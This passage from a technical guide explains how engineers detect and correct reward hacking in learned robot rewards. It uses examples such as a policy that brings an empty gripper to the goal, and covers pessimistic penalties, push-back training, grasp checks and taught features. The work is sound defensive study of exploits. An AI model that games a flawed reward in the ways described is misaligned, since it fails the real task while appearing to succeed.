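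False alarms can also outnumber correct flags. Suppose 5% of a policy's rollouts are exploits and the rest are good new behaviour, and the ensemble detects 80% of the exploits with a 10% false-alarm rate. It then flags 4% of all rollouts correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable for choosing videos for a person to review, but an automatic penalty at the same threshold would mostly punish good behaviour.

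None of the studies discussed here ran this procedure on encoders trained only on successful demonstrations. Brown and colleagues came closest, with five separately trained Atari networks, but those networks learned from ranked play, and the idle-policy test covered only one kind of exploit and one ensemble size.

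## Correcting the reward once a problem is flagged

A flagged state may have the wrong reward because the head extrapolated badly or because the encoder discarded relevant information. The reward may also be correct, and the state merely new. The mildest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward model's output without changing the model. An engineer can also retrain the model on unfamiliar states, check that one step of the task is complete before rewarding the next, or add information that the demonstrations lacked.

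### Subtracting the uncertainty

A pessimistic reward is the average prediction minus k standard deviations, m(s) − kσ(s), where m and σ come from sampled heads or an ensemble. It needs no new data, so an engineer can apply it as soon as the predictions diverge, but k is hard to choose.

When the gripper's encoder kept both x and y, sampled heads gave a full gripper at the goal a mean reward of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and an empty one a mean of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Suppose the empty gripper also arrives sooner, which adds 0.10 to its reward. Suppose the policy could also find a new and truly better way to carry the object, with a mean reward of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

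| k | Demonstrated success | Empty gripper | New, better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Carrying the object scores higher than dropping it once k exceeds 0.14. Above 0.83, the demonstrated success also wrongly scores higher than the better solution. Any k between these values ranks all three correctly, but finding that range requires examples of both an exploit and a good new solution. The range also depends on how the engineer measured σ. When the heads started with very similar weights, the standard deviation for the empty gripper was only 0.014, and k would have to exceed 6 for carrying to score higher than dropping.

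If the encoder kept only x, no value of k works. The two grippers have the same mean and standard deviation, so any penalty is equal for both and the faster, empty one stays 0.10 ahead.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The score of an action is

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average of five estimates of the return that follows the action, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of several annotators' rewards for the action. With the paper's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. Applied to the rewards in the table, with σ_h = 0, the formula gives 0.94 for the demonstrated success, 0.64 for the empty gripper and 0.92 for the better solution, which narrowly loses.

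Division never turns a positive score negative, and Singha argues that this makes learning more stable. But division raises negative scores, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. For example, a score of −4 becomes −2 when the total uncertainty is 1. As with Xu and Denil's gate, an engineer would first have to shift a negative reward upwards.

The main test used a 10 × 10 grid with three trap squares and a goal that gave a reward of 10. Each visit to a trap gave a reward of 4, although the true objective penalized it. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

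The discounting agent's average reward was only 1.23, though. That is exactly what an agent would earn in a 100-step episode with 2.74 trap visits, a loss of 0.1 on each of the other 97.26 steps, and no visit to the goal. The same calculation reproduces the average rewards of the four other methods to two decimal places. The paper gives a limit of 80 steps for this grid, which doesn't fit its averages. So the discounting agent learned to avoid the traps, but apparently none of the five methods learned to reach the goal.

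The test also made the uncertainty easy to detect, because its three annotators were simulated and programmed to disagree about the trap squares. On a smaller grid, estimating both uncertainties without acting on them reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by the agent's own disagreement cut visits to 4, discounting by the annotators' disagreement cut them to 9, and using both cut them to zero. This is evidence that discounting works when the uncertainty is high in the places the agent should avoid.

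Singha assumes that an increasing function of the uncertainty bounds the reward error. With φ = x, a success and an empty gripper at the goal have the same uncertainty, but the error is 0 for the success and 1 for the empty gripper. The bound would be useless because it would have to allow an error of 1 even for an ordinary success.

### Training the reward on unfamiliar states

A penalty leaves the wrong prediction in place. If the policy is still collecting experience, an engineer can use that experience to change the prediction.

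Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, do this with a model that looks at a first frame, a current frame and a goal frame and predicts progress as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On demonstrations, the target mean is the share of the frames between the first and the goal that have already passed. On the policy's own rollouts, the target mean is 0.9 times whatever the model currently predicts. If i and g are the positions of the first and goal frames, this push-back loss is

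KL( N(βμ, 1/(g − i)²) ‖ the model's prediction ), with β = 0.9.

Each update treats the target as a constant, so repeated updates keep lowering the prediction. If the model fitted each new target exactly, seven updates would roughly halve the prediction. Meanwhile, continued training on the demonstrations keeps the predictions for demonstrated states from falling.

We can work out where the two forces balance. Suppose each batch has equal numbers of frames from the demonstrations and the rollouts, and the model can fit each state separately. For a state with demonstrated progress δ and density ratio ρ, the demonstrations pull the prediction up in proportion to ρ(δ − μ), and push-back pulls it down in proportion to (1 − β)μ. These are equal when

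μ = δ × ρ / (ρ + 1 − β).

A state equally common in both sets keeps 91% of its progress, and a state absent from the demonstrations keeps none. Push-back therefore acts like a density-ratio penalty built into the reward model.

Push-back has one advantage over a penalty computed on frozen features, because Ayalew and colleagues keep training the encoder too. If the policy's rollouts show an empty gripper at the goal, training on lower targets for those frames can push the encoder to start recording y. With a frozen encoder that kept only x, full and empty grippers would get the same prediction, and push-back would lower both equally.

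The tests covered six simulated tasks, each with 100 successful demonstrations and five training runs. Push-back helped most with opening a door and hammering. Without push-back, the method still beat every competing method at opening a drawer and reaching for a point. In the reaching task, the return fell during training, and it fell more with push-back.

Ayalew and colleagues also penalize uncertainty, by subtracting 0.4 times the entropy of the predicted distribution. Halving σ therefore raises the reward by 0.28, as much as completing more than a quarter of the task. But in both demonstrations and rollouts, the target for σ depends mainly on how far apart the first and goal frames are. The targets don't make σ larger for unfamiliar states, so σ is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

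Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, change the target. They pull every prediction on the policy's rollouts towards a normal distribution with mean zero and a large standard deviation σ₀, by adding this term to the loss:

β KL( the model's prediction ‖ N(0, σ₀²) ).

β sets the strength of the pull. In an unfamiliar state, the model should then predict no progress, with a wide spread. The spread could serve as a flag, although ProgAgent's reward uses only the mean.

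ProgAgent's reward is γΦ(current frame) − Φ(previous frame), where the potential Φ is the predicted mean. Adding such a term to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but in ProgAgent's training loop the term is the whole reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted rewards sum to γᵀΦ(last frame) − Φ(first frame), so the policy affects the return only through the last frame. If Φ ignored y, an empty gripper that ended at the goal would still receive the full return.

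ProgAgent pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts, opened a door in 73.5% and closed a window in 72.6%. A competing model-based agent succeeded in 98.5%, 71.3% and 68.4% of attempts, and Rank2Reward in 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of ProgAgent's reward, because ProgAgent also has several mechanisms for remembering earlier tasks. The ablation is more relevant, and it showed that removing push-back substantially reduced both success on the window task and average performance across the tasks.

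When the policy learns from fixed recordings, there are no rollouts to push back. *SR-Reward* makes its own unfamiliar states by adding random noise to the demonstrator's states and actions. Its reward is the length of a vector that adds up, with discounting, the features the demonstrator goes on to produce, so states and actions on the demonstrator's usual path score highly. For a noisy copy (s̃, ã) of a demonstrated pair (s, a), the loss is

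(r(s̃, ã) − α r(s, a))², where α = exp(−‖φ(s, a) − φ(s̃, ã)‖ / σ²).

The paper uses σ = 0.3 for its robot-arm tasks. At that setting, a copy at a feature distance of 0.03 should keep 72% of the original reward, and one at a distance of 0.3 should keep only 4%. The paper's rule of thumb is to set the noise to the median standard deviation of the recorded states and actions, and σ to three to seven times that value.

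On three of these tasks, training with the negative samples gave results similar to or better than training without them, and the samples made more difference on the harder tasks. With the samples, SR-Reward reached normalized returns of 96.7 for picking up a cube, 71.0 for stacking cubes and 51.6 for turning a tap, compared with 91.8, 51.4 and 20.3 for behaviour cloning.

The protection works only near the demonstrations. A simulated runner trained by trial and error did notably worse with a frozen SR-Reward than with the true reward, and the paper recommends the method mainly for fixed recordings. In the gripper example, noise of 0.03 would almost never turn a full gripper (y = 1) into an empty one (y = 0). Even if it did, an encoder whose output doesn't depend on y would put the two at a distance of zero. If the action were unchanged, α would be 1, and the loss would train the model to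 give the empty gripper full reward.

### Checking a step before rewarding the next

If the engineer already knows which step the policy skips, checking that step directly is simpler than making the whole reward cautious. Yang and colleagues reward robot arms according to the stage of the task and use a small network to confirm the grasp. With K stages numbered from 0, the reward in stage k is (k + p)/K, where p is the progress within the stage, from 0 to 1.

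Suppose the four stages are approaching, grasping, moving and placing. If the model assigns an empty gripper at the target to the placing stage, the gripper earns a reward of 3/4 plus up to 1/4. If the grasp check keeps the gripper in the grasping stage, it earns at most 1/2.

The failure in the gripper example actually occurred when Yang and colleagues removed the check from two simulated tasks. The reward moved to the next stage before the gripper had a secure hold, and the policy then often travelled to the target empty or dropped the object on the way. Their tests, with four training runs each with and without the check, show that the check matters, although they report learning curves and not how often each failure occurred.

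Two more safeguards handle unfamiliar images. If an autoencoder reconstructs recent frames badly, the stage returns to 0. Within a stage, the model mixes its own progress estimate with the progress of the most similar demonstration frames. If the Mahalanobis distance d is too large, p drops to zero. The model's own estimate has weight 1/(1 + exp(κd)), where κ is a positive constant. Since d is never negative, this weight is at most one half, so the similar frames count at least as much even when the state is familiar.

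The complete method did about as well as a handwritten reward at pulling a cube (95.9% against 95.5% success) and pushing one (94.3% against 93.1%). At picking up a cube, the only one of the three tasks that requires grasping, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the handwritten reward. A grasp check can remove one exploit and still leave the rest of the reward inadequate.

A check also needs information that the main encoder may have lost, so it should use its own features or another sensor, such as one that measures how wide the gripper is open. Its training examples should show empty grippers along the whole route. If they all came from the start of the task, the check could learn to recognize the starting position instead of the missing object. Luo and colleagues' re-rendered reward is a similar check for robots that move the wrong object, but neither check can catch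 a failure that nobody anticipated.

### Adding failures, rankings or a feature

If the features distinguish the failure from success, a few new labels or rankings can correct the reward head. Brown and colleagues did this for Seaquest by adding a single ranking of an idle run.

Failures can also be useful without any change to the reward. On a real robot, Ayalew and colleagues recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts at each of four tasks. In some failures, the gripper came down a few centimetres beside a cup. They scored each frame with a progress model trained on 1.29 million frames of people working in kitchens, then cloned the recorded actions, weighting each frame by exp(0.1r), where r is its reward. This method had the highest success rate on all four tasks. The weights are surprisingly mild, because an extra unit of reward raises a frame's weight by 11%.

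If a frozen encoder maps success and failure to the same features, new labels cannot correct the reward, because any head on those features gives both the same reward. If the encoder can change, one label is enough in the gripper example. The linear encoder ax + by + c must output x for every full gripper, so a = 1 and b + c = 0. A label of 0 for the empty gripper at the goal adds the condition a + c = 0, so c = −1 and b = 1. The new reward, x + y − 1, still increases as an empty gripper approaches the goal, but it is always one unit higher for a full gripper in the same position.

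To decide whether to retrain the encoder, an engineer can adapt the earlier test on staged failures, replacing the nearest-neighbour score with a small nonlinear classifier. The engineer trains the classifier on labelled successes and failures that end in the same place, then tests it on held-out episodes. If it can distinguish successes from failures using the frozen features, the head is at fault. If it can do so only with the raw sensor readings or a broader encoder's features, the engineer should retrain, extend or replace the encoder. Any change to the encoder changes the inputs of every head and detector built on it, so the engineer has to refit them and reset their thresholds.

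Extending the encoder can take less data than retraining it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the head is. Their method lets a person teach the robot missing features one at a time.

To teach "close to the laptop", the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves the arm away. Bobu and colleagues call this path a feature trace, and the feature should decrease along it. A network learns the feature from the robot's raw state using the Bradley–Terry model, with every earlier state in a trace ranked above every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average in one experiment, gives 465 comparisons. A second loss pushes the feature's values at the start of all traces towards each other, and does the same for its values at the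 end.

They also have a way to notice that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot computes the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence in those features is proportional to

1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²).

Suppose the robot knows only the height of the cup. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop with a force of 5, which also raises the cup a little. A force of 1 straight up would have raised it by the same amount. The difference between the squared forces is 25 − 1 = 24. If the person had pushed straight up with a force of 1.1, the difference would have been 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and the robot's confidence would have been more than 100 times as high. When confidence is low, the robot asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update the weights.

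This test can expose a property that every encoder in an ensemble has dropped, because the evidence comes from a person who can see that property. However, it requires someone to watch and intervene.

In experiments with a real robot arm, four traces were enough to learn the distance to a table or a laptop well, but more complicated features needed more traces. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught features to a simulated arm, and their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. In three tasks with one feature missing, adding the taught feature gave a more accurate reward across the arm's reachable positions than training a neural network on demonstrations.

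The traces can also be too narrow. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in their data, so they used only one of them for each feature. Someone teaching "holding the object" should therefore show the gripper both full and empty in many positions.

### The cost to good behaviour

Penalties and push-back both lower the reward for good behaviour that the demonstrations lack. In the earlier example of a policy that finishes early and leaves the bowl on the plate, the density ratio at the goal was 0.04, so the push-back formula lowers predicted progress there from 1 to 0.29. A halfway state that is equally common in the demonstrations and the rollouts keeps a predicted progress of 0.45, so the policy would earn more per step by waiting halfway than by staying at the goal.

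The return fell in *PROGRESSOR*'s reaching task, where the policy reached its highest success rate after about a tenth of training. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that it fell because push-back kept penalizing behaviour that had become close to the expert's.

The stage reward has a more severe form of the same weakness. If a new tablecloth triggers its autoencoder, a robot in the last of four stages can lose at least three quarters of the maximum reward in one step. Xu and Denil's gate, which removes the reward from unfamiliar states, can cause a similar loss.

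An engineer can reduce this drawback by having a person or simulator confirm some of the policy's successes and adding those to the demonstrations. If the bowl at rest becomes as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's rollouts, its ratio returns to 1 and its predicted progress to 0.91. The engineer can also stop push-back once independently measured success levels off. Both remedies require a measure of success that doesn't come from the learned reward.

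### From a flag to a correction

The first step is to pause training and save the flagged rollouts. A person or simulator then decides whether the robot did the task. If it did, the rollouts belong with the demonstrations and the reward needs no penalty. If it failed, the kind of flag suggests what to do next.

| Flag | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one encoder disagree | The data do not determine the head | Subtract kσ for now; label or rank some of these runs and refit the head |
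| Separately trained encoders disagree | The demonstrations never varied some property | Subtract kσ for now; find the property, then retrain with labelled examples of it |
| A shift detector or density ratio flags failures, but the heads agree | The head extrapolates wrongly, or its encoder has merged states | Run the classifier test; use push-back if the encoder can still change |
| A known failure scores as well as success, with no other flag | Probably the encoder | Run the classifier test; if it fails, add a separate check, teach the feature or retrain |
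| A person's correction does not fit the known features | A missing feature | Collect feature traces and add the feature |
| Learned reward rises but measured success does not | Not yet known | Watch the highest-scoring runs, then treat what they show as a known failure |

When the classifier test succeeds, the lasting correction that takes the least work is to refit the head with the labelled failures. When the test fails, the engineer should not spend time tuning k on the same features.

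After any correction, the engineer trains a new policy from the original starting point and counts each type of failure without using the reward. Continuing from the exploiting policy would make the result harder to interpret, since that policy may keep its old behavior even under a good reward. If a new failure appears, the engineer adds it to the labelled set and goes through the table again.
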